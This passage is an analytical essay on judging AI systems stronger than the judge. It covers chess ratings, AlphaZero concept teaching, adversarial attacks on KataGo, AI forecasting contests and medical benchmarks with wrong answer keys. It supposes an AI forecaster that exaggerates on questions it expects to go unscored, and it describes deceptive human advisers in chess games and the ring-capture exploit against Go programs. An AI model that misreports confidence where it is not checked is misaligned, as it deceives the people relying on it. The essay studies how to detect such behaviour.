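In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagined watching a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. He could predict either player's move only by looking for the best one he could find himself, so he would make the same prediction for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that Kasparov will win, and a loss or draw would count against that belief.

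He compared this to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport, because they know the driver wants to get there and is able to.

Readers objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, yet nobody credits gravity with intelligence. One answer is that how the ball bounces at each point explains where it ends up, without supposing that it is aiming at anything. If a barrier blocks the hole, the ball stops somewhere else, while a driver who meets a closed road finds another. A different reader pointed out that a thermostat also varies its actions to reach a fixed result. This objection is stronger because it shows that reaching a predictable goal by unpredictable steps doesn't take much intelligence. Kasparov differs from a thermostat in how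 much opposition he can overcome, and people know about that from his record.

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (October 2008), Yudkowsky added that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. A reader replied that an opponent who moves at random is just as surprising, but that each surprise from such an opponent makes a player more confident of winning.

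Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a later article on the same idea, compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. Suppose you state, at every turn, how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You would then make the same forecast of the next move for both machines but expect different results. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you have probably missed a reason the move is good, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably one you rightly thought was bad.

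A surprising move should therefore raise or lower an observer's confidence that the player will win, depending on how strong the observer already believes the player is. Commentators who thought AlphaGo might start playing badly at any moment were right to suspect a mistake at move 37. Someone already convinced that it was stronger than Lee should have become more confident that it would win. Yudkowsky explains how to use a belief that one player is stronger, but observers have to get that belief from another source, usually earlier results.

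### Measuring the gap

Chess players turn results into numbers with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger player will score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

After a game, each player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the player's actual score, E is the score the formula predicted, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. The ratings of players who do better than predicted rise until the predictions match their results. The formula implies that E/(1 − E) = 10^(gap/400), so each 400-point increase in the rating gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

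| Gap in Elo points | Stronger side's share | Weaker side's points per 100 games | Chance of 20 straight losses, ignoring draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.909 | 9.1 | 15% |
| 800 | 0.990 | 1.0 | 82% |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99.8% |

Someone who always loses to an engine can tell that it is stronger but, past a certain point, can't tell by how much. After twenty straight losses, they can be fairly sure that the engine is much stronger, but they have little evidence about whether the gap is 800 rating points or 1,600. Both gaps make twenty losses very likely, so the result favours the larger one by a factor of only about 1.2. They would have to lose about 300 games in a row before the smaller gap became hard to believe, because an 800-point gap would produce such a run only 5% of the time.

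A ladder of intermediate engines makes it possible to estimate a large gap in strength between two players who never meet. Suppose engine A scores 0.909 against a person, and engines B, C and D each score 0.909 against the engine before. The weaker player in each match still scores some points, so a hundred games are enough for a decent estimate of each gap. The four gaps of 400 points add up to 1,600, so D should beat the person with odds of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000 to 1.

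While the best people could still beat chess programs, a program's strength could be measured by which human players it beat. According to the lecture notes *Chess and Informatics*, programs could beat club players in the 1960s, won a first game against a master in 1978 and beat a grandmaster in a match in 1988. After Kasparov, the strongest human player, lost to a computer in 1997, engines could be measured only against each other. *Playing Chess With the Devil* put the ratings of engines running on laptops well above 3,100 at a time when the best people struggled to reach 2,900. Some engine rating lists now go above 3,600, but engine and human ratings are only loosely comparable because engines and people rarely play each other.

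In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim contrasts the ladder with asking grandmasters to grade an engine's moves. Grading would have worked for decades from 1970, because engines that played more like grandmasters were better. It would have begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters recommended were no longer always the ones that won. Matches between engines didn't have this limit. Manheim says we also know from these matches that engines didn't pull far ahead of the best people until around a decade after Deep Blue.

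The ladder depends on people being able to identify the winner without expertise. There is no equivalent of checkmate between two programs that give medical advice. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars. Accident counts can show that they are safer than human drivers, but because the cars have to obey the speed limit, nobody finds out whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. Even in chess, the method is less informative for the best engines, which draw most of their games from the normal starting position. Testers have to start games from positions that favour one side to get decisive results.

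### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Ratings show that an engine is stronger but not why, so they don't help anyone play better. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from the activity of its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

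They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. (By the formula, the stronger version should score about 0.61 against the weaker. The preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives 0.68.) In each position they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. The network represents every position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a direction v in that space such that

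v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at each step of the line, while keeping v as simple as possible by minimising the sum of its absolute values. Such a direction is a candidate for whatever made AlphaZero prefer the line. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't account for them better than human games did.

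The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

All four did better the second time. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

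In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, though the detour looks pointless. Some moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but would be lost without that pawn move. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the idea clever. Solving new puzzles is the right test of understanding, and the grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

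Another case shows that a player can choose the correct move without fully understanding the idea behind it. A grandmaster picked AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed an important queen move in the plan behind it. In the final round, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's choice in a related position.

The evidence is suggestive but thin. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. However, eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles over 13 concepts can't give a standard error much below 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, and the grandmasters may have learned only to look for counterintuitive moves, as the researchers acknowledge. AlphaZero also supplied the answer key, so a grandmaster who found an equally good alternative would have scored nothing.

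The filtering further limits the conclusion, because the grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker network could learn from examples. The experiment makes it likely that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it doesn't show how many, and the pupils were among the best players alive. The researchers say it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

### Advisers who lie

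Grandmasters had no reason to think that AlphaZero was trying to mislead them. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first of a series of informal games exploring what happens when advisers might be deceptive. A player called Alex A faced the engine Komodo 12 with help from three stronger players. Zane, one of the three, gave honest advice, while the other two pretended to help but wanted Alex to lose. Someone else had assigned the roles privately and at random. The design requires advisers who reliably beat the opponent and an opponent who reliably beats the player, so that the player needs the advice to win.

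One dishonest adviser recommended moving the king into the corner. Alex and both of the other advisers, including the second liar, thought it was a terrible move, but the adviser felt unable to back down. The lie failed because Alex was good enough at chess to detect it. A liar in this game has to find losing moves that look reasonable to the player, which presumably gets easier as the gap in ability between them grows.

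A few games among volunteers can't show how often such lies succeed, and a loss to an engine is little evidence of who persuaded whom. One reader suggested starting with a simpler test, in which a person gets honest advice from two engines and tries to work out which is stronger. Engines rated 1,800 and 2,100 might be easier or harder to tell apart than engines rated 2,700 and 3,300. The gap in strength is much larger in the second pair, where the stronger engine's expected score per game is 0.97 rather than 0.85, but an ordinary player might not understand either engine's advice. The same reader wondered whether people would side with the weaker adviser because its reasoning is more like theirs, which could lead a judge to choose the wrong adviser even when both are honest.

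Chess also makes the honest side's job easier because, given enough time, advisers who disagree can play out both lines on the board and show the player what happens. The debate protocol, covered in a later section, is meant for questions where nobody can do that.

### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs

The commentators suspected that move 37 was a mistake, but it probably wasn't. People can make the opposite error by assuming that a program with a superhuman record must have a good reason for whatever it does.

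In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues presented a program they had trained to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it. It won by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it.

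People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including training KataGo on the dangerous positions and changing the design of its network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past all three.

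These results don't fit on an Elo scale. The attacking program's 97% score implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's. Amateurs beat the attacker, so they should be rated higher still, yet KataGo beats any amateur who doesn't know the trick practically every time. Adding up the rating gaps between engines on the ladder has the same weakness, because it assumes that whoever beats a strong player will also beat weaker ones.

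KataGo's neglect of the ring was also a surprising move by a stronger player. A spectator following Yudkowsky's rule would have wrongly become more confident that KataGo was winning, because the rule relies on KataGo's record against opponents who weren't looking for this weakness. Reading the board worked better, since a moderately good player could see that the ring was in danger and check by counting its remaining empty points. A weaker judge can therefore catch a superhuman system's mistake if the judge knows how to check for it.

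### One scale or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that people should expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same domain. They call such intelligence "strange", in contrast to "familiar" human intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any formula that produced a single score would have equally plausible rivals that gave different results.

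Their main examples of such errors come from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no person would notice. Critics take this as proof that the programs don't understand anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being that didn't fall for them. They argue that neither a bizarre failure nor an excellent score on one kind of test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

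This argument is a convincing warning against reading too much into one result, and KataGo is a stronger example than the classifiers because it failed at the task where it was superhuman. But the argument goes too far if it is meant to rule out ranking minds at all. A system that did better than another at every task would rank higher however anyone weighted the tasks. People who want a system for a particular purpose also have a reason to weight some tasks more than others, so their scale isn't arbitrary, even if a different user would need a different one.

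Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise that a single number hides more when abilities are less closely correlated. Among current language models, abilities seem fairly well correlated, since the imitation trials and standard benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order. But their developers built them in similar ways, and the pattern may not hold between a model and a person. IQ tests raise the same problem, because puzzle-solving may go along with other abilities in people, but that is no reason to expect the same of a machine that solves the puzzles.

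Chess and Go ratings give the most weight to the opponents a player faces most often, so they predict results very well as long as the same sort of opponent keeps turning up. KataGo's rating reliably predicted its results against professionals, but it was almost useless for predicting games against an amateur who had learned to surround its ring-shaped groups of stones.

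## Forecasting contests: judging by what happens

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war often disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. He collected predictions that events would prove right or wrong and waited for the outcomes, instead of trying to settle which analyst argued best. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of people who were good at forecasting and called them superforecasters.

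Tetlock didn't need to be a good forecaster to find this out, just as a spectator doesn't need to play chess to see who won. But a single outcome doesn't show whether a forecast was right. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been right. A judge can therefore only rank forecasters over many questions, and needs a way to score them.

### Why honesty pays

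The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose the true chance of the event is q and the forecast is p. The average score is then

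q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term of the final expression measures the forecaster's error, and it is zero only when p = q. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecast can reduce it. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper because the same algebra works when q stands for the forecaster's own belief. It would not be proper without the squaring, because someone who believed the chance was 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

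The second term makes scores hard to compare fairly when forecasters answer different questions. Someone who says 0.8 about events with a true chance of 0.95 is off by 0.15 but averages a score of 0.07, far better than the 0.21 of the exact forecaster above, whose questions were harder.

### How many questions it takes

If every event in a contest had a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who always said 0.7 would beat one who always said 0.5 by an average of 0.04 per question. On any one question, the first would either gain 0.16 on the second or lose 0.24, with a standard deviation of about 0.183. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.183/√n, so the expected lead reaches two standard errors at about 84 questions. Even then, the better forecaster would finish behind about 2% of the time.

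If the second forecaster says 0.65, the average lead shrinks to 0.0025, and telling the two apart takes about 1,340 questions. In general, separating an exact forecaster from one who is always off by d takes 16q(1 − q)/d² questions, so halving the error quadruples the number. The questions must also be independent, because ten questions about the same election give much less evidence than ten about unrelated events.

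### An AI champion and a tie

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup, open to newcomers and experienced forecasters, with new questions every week and $5,000 in prizes. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the spring, people had come first and second, and an AI third.

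According to the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Cup has about fifty questions a season and luck plays a large part in the results. If all fifty events had a true chance of 0.7, the results could distinguish someone who forecast exactly that only from someone who was off by about 0.26 or more. More than 1,100 people entered the spring Cup, so the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Even de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such placings to exhibition results in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

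Metaculus also runs a more controlled contest called FutureEval. It picks ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", for their past records, and ten bots for their scores on a separate set of questions. Lucky scores in qualifying therefore don't count towards the final result. It combines each group's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions. In the spring 2026 round, the teams had 99 questions in common. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

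The scoring uses logarithms, which also give a proper rule. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. The scores in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column shows what each score would mean on a typical yes-or-no question.

| Round | Bot team's average score | Pros' lead statistically significant? | Bots' probability where the Pros said 70% |
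|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8% |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equal, because the figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The contest could have detected a gap as large as the one in 2025, but would probably have missed one of three or four points.

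An AI can win the Cup in the same season that the bots fail to beat the Pros because the Cup ranks individuals from an open field, while FutureEval compares a team of bots with a team of people Metaculus selected for their skill. When Wilson ranked the summer's Pros and bots individually, Pros took the top four places, and bots took four of the top ten, up from one in the spring. The two contests suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months, but neither shows that AI forecasting is superhuman.

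In the summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. A judge would have done better to find out which bots had good records than to count how many agreed.

### Borrowed accuracy

A third comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, has produced more argument. Tetlock is the institute's president. On the benchmark's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford puts the typical superforecaster at 68.9, the best specialised AI at 68.8 and ordinary people at 62.8. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* called several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

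But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complains that the human scores come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The company has an obvious interest, but the complaint is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

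The company's other objection is more serious. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. The AI systems could see the price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system can get the market's score by copying the price, without any insight of its own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with the price directly. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it, so people have not been shown to beat the price here either.

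A record built on copying market forecasts would be weak evidence of how well a system would do on questions with no market, though this may not matter to someone who only wants a good probability where a market exists. The Pros-and-bots contest is better evidence in this respect, because Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

A single success doesn't show who forecasts better either. Good Judgment points out that its forecasters put the chance of an American interest-rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. They were right, but a 100% forecast beats a 92% forecast by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. The company says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, which would be much better evidence.

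### Questions that events don't settle

Goldman thought a track record was perhaps the best evidence a novice could have, and forecasting shows why. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at giving plausible justifications, and that a prediction lets people test them. A system can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, and it can't change the outcome by being persuasive. The judge doesn't have to work out the right answer either. But somebody has to count the failures as well as the successes, which nobody seems to have done for GOLEM's predictions. Reported profits have the same weakness. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months, but people whose AIs lost money have less reason to mention it.

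Even a complete record is evidence of skill only on the kinds of question it includes. De Neufville attributes much of the AI systems' success to research. One agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Such research helps when the relevant document exists, but there are no election results yet for 2060, and nobody can score forecasts about 2060 until then.

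Forecasts that are accurate on average can also be poor on a particular subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good forecasters seem to do badly on AI progress. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance of happening by the end of the year. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and bad luck wouldn't keep producing errors in the same direction.

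Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to judge for a different reason, because even a large error takes many questions to detect. If a type of accident has a true chance of 1 in 100, then by the formula above it would take almost 2,000 independent questions to separate a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 from one who correctly says 1 in 100.

People who want advice usually need to compare what would happen under different choices, but they can observe only the result of the choice they make. A forecaster can make a *conditional* forecast, such as the chance of a recession if the Democrats win an election, and a judge can score it if they win. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

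Even perfect conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election and stays that way whoever wins. The Democrats win 80% of the time in a bad economy and 40% in a good one. The chance of a bad economy after the election is then 67% if the Democrats win and 25% if they lose, although the result has no effect on the economy. A forecaster who gave these numbers would get an excellent score, but it would be a mistake to use them as voting advice.

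Alexander mentions two possible remedies. An AI could make forecasts for every combination of relevant circumstances, so that the comparison holds everything fixed except who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for a machine. Researchers at the institute are also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This lets them check causal forecasts, but only about the game. Using the results to judge advice about real elections assumes that skill in the game carries over, which nobody can test directly.

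These limits mean that even the best evidence available on such questions may be weak, but they don't make credentials or eloquence better evidence than a forecasting record. Someone who can't wait until 2060 to score a forecast probably can't assess the argument for it either.

### Honesty where nobody keeps score

The proof that honest forecasts score best applies only to forecasts that may be scored. Suppose a forecaster gains 0.02 × d by exaggerating a probability by d, perhaps because the client likes the answer, and loses d² on average on the Brier score if the question is scored. If every question is scored, the best exaggeration for the forecaster is one percentage point. If only one in ten is scored, it is ten points. If none are scored, there is no penalty for exaggerating.

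An AI system could behave like this without a secret plan if developers trained it for accuracy on questions that resolve and for users' approval on the rest, since users may prefer confident or welcome answers. But a system trained to forecast honestly might also answer other questions honestly. The contest results fit both possibilities, because contests score only the questions that resolve.

A judge could learn more by asking many questions and secretly scoring a random sample. If the forecaster can't tell which questions count, and the penalty is large enough to outweigh whatever it gains by exaggerating, its best policy is to answer each one as if it might be scored. The judge could also include questions that look unanswerable but whose answers are already in a sealed file. This wouldn't work for a question about the year 2100, because the forecaster would know too that nobody could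 score it in time.

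## Medicine: when the answer key comes from the people being surpassed

The answer key in a forecasting contest comes from events, but in medical tests of AI it usually comes from doctors. To test a program that looks for cancer on scans, developers ask specialists to label a set of scans, then count how often the program agrees. This works well as long as the specialists are better than the program. Manheim asks what would happen if a program could detect a cancer that no human can see. The specialists would have labelled that scan healthy, so the program's correct answer would be counted as an error.

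### A perfect program that scores 92%

Suppose specialists have labelled 1,000 scans as showing cancer or not, and 80 of the labels are wrong. A program that is right about every scan would match only the 920 correct labels, so it would score 92%.

A second program learned from specialists and picked up their habits. It matches 900 of the 920 correct labels and repeats 70 of the 80 mistakes, so it scores 97%. But it is right about only 910 scans (91%), which are the 900 plus the ten where it disagreed with a wrong label. A hospital that chose by score would buy this program instead of the one that is never wrong.

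Where a label is correct, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. Any difference between the score and the true accuracy must therefore come from the wrong labels. Each mistake the program repeats earns it a point it doesn't deserve, and each one it avoids costs it a point it does deserve. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the program repeats a share r of those mistakes, then

score − true accuracy = er − e(1 − r) = e(2r − 1).

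With e = 0.08, the perfect program (r = 0) scores eight points too low, and the second program (r = 0.875) scores six points too high.

Wrong labels alone don't reverse a ranking. If a program with accuracy p is equally likely to be right whether or not the specialists were, its score is e + (1 − 2e)p. The better of two such programs still scores higher, though the gap between them shrinks by 16% in this example. The ranking can go wrong when one program shares the specialists' mistakes and the other doesn't. This is a realistic danger because developers often train programs on labels from the same kind of specialist who writes the test.

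Some tests make agreement with experts the explicit goal. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists one called SCT-Bench. It has 750 questions about how a new piece of information should change a diagnosis or treatment plan, and the scoring depends on how a panel of experts answered. Systems that get nearly everything right on medical knowledge tests may still do badly on this one. A low score doesn't show whether a system handles conflicting information badly or just differently from the panel, and sometimes better.

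### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Auditors have found an error rate much higher than 8% in a prominent AI test, Humanity's Last Exam. It has 2,500 questions at about PhD level, and its makers designed it so that the leading models of the time would fail. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and some independent experts to check the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. If the published research is right, someone who answered every one of these questions correctly would score no more than about 70% on them.

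The way the makers chose questions probably caused many of these errors. They accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and a good model will be marked wrong on nearly every question whose official answer is false. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have false answers, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and five faulty ones survive, so 21% of the exam is faulty. If the models solve 90% of the sound ones, the faulty share rises to 34%. Reviewers could have removed the faulty questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

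FutureHouse has since released a smaller, vetted set of questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a later, more systematic revision, which left some disputed questions for others to settle. It reports that the flaws distorted measurements of both accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The perfect scan program would be right to report certainty every time, but it would look overconfident because its answers matched the key only 92% of the time.

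Experts didn't have to trust FutureHouse's AI agent to use it to correct a test for AI systems, because it could point to published papers that they could read themselves. But this method finds only the mistakes that the auditor doesn't share. If the hospital rechecked every scan on which the perfect program disagreed with the label, it could correct all 80 mistakes. Rechecking the 30 scans on which the second program disagrees with the labels would correct ten mistakes and leave 70.

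Rechecking also works only if experts can recognise the right answer once someone points it out. They often can, as with a chemistry paper they had overlooked. But if no specialist can see a cancer, a second look will only confirm the wrong label.

### Waiting for the outcome

A cancer that nobody can see on today's scan may be obvious in a year. Manheim proposes scoring the program against what later happens to the patients, though he thinks it unlikely that anyone will bother. Comparing two programs this way needn't take much work. If they agree about a patient, they are both right or both wrong, so that patient can't help to rank them. The two programs in the example disagree about 90 of the 1,000 scans, so a hospital would only have to follow up those 90 people to find out which is better.

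Medical outcomes are less clear-cut than the result of a chess game. If doctors biopsy only the patients they are worried about, a cancer that only the program flagged may take longer to reach the records, and until then the program looks wrong. Some cancers found a year after the scan will also have started after it. Both problems become manageable if the hospital examines everyone in the comparison equally carefully and includes some patients whom neither the program nor the doctors flagged. If 1% of those patients have cancer a year later, compared with 30% of the patients whom only the program flagged, the program probably detected something real.

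Treatment is harder to judge. Manheim imagines a system that correctly recommends a drug doctors would normally avoid for a given patient. The doctors would reject the advice, so nobody would find out what the drug would have done. He concludes that we would have no way to tell that the system was right.

Manheim's argument goes slightly too far, because a randomised trial could settle the question. Researchers would give half the patients the system's treatment and half the usual one, then count recoveries. Nobody would need to understand why the better treatment worked. But a review board would have to approve the trial, and it would have good reason to refuse if every expert thought the treatment dangerous and the only argument for it was that the system had recommended it. The argument is therefore strongest where a system's recommendations differ most from expert opinion.

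### Microsoft's simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in Science of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. It works through a case step by step, whereas most medical AI receives all the information at once (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described an earlier version. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two track the cost and check for errors.

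In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test supported the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

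EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the Science study's results for two sets of cases. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from The New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

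For the complex cases, the correct diagnosis was the one the journal had published. The doctors who treated those patients could examine them, see the results of real tests and think for much longer than the physicians in the study, who started from a few sentences. The answer key therefore came from people who knew far more about the cases than the people being tested did. This solves much of Manheim's problem, because MAI-DxO could surpass general physicians and still be marked correct.

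A system graded against hospitals' published diagnoses cannot get credit for surpassing those hospitals, since the highest possible score is complete agreement with them. If a hospital published a wrong diagnosis, a system that found the right one would lose a point. A superhuman diagnostician would be most useful in cases that no hospital could solve, but the test excludes these because they have no published diagnosis to grade against.

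If a published diagnosis was wrong, the simulation would also have tended to support it. Another AI model, the "gatekeeper", had the full case file and answered questions about the patient. When someone ordered a test that the published report didn't mention, the gatekeeper invented a result that fitted the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. None gave away the diagnosis, but that doesn't rule out invented results that supported a wrong one.

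A third model graded the diagnoses using a rubric written by physicians, and accepted an answer if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis would. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, usually because the model had been too strict. The earlier version does not seem to have succeeded by remembering the cases, because it did about as well on the 56 most recent ones, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended.

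The comparison with people is less secure. The physicians were generalists working alone, who would normally refer many such patients to specialists. None of the journal's patients was healthy, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. The emergency cases are more ordinary, and Lapid says they came from a major database of emergency admissions. Their answer key was presumably the hospital's recorded diagnosis, which probably received less scrutiny than a journal article. The test on those cases is closer to the one with the 1,000 scans.

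Burden argues that the point of evaluating a system is to predict how it will perform in use, and simulated patients give only limited help with that. EconoTimes reports that real patients will talk to MAI-DxO in a planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. That would be more realistic, but if the physicians' opinions serve as the answer key, the system will be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with them. The researchers could avoid this by also recording what the patients turned out to have.

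### Doctors with better advice at hand

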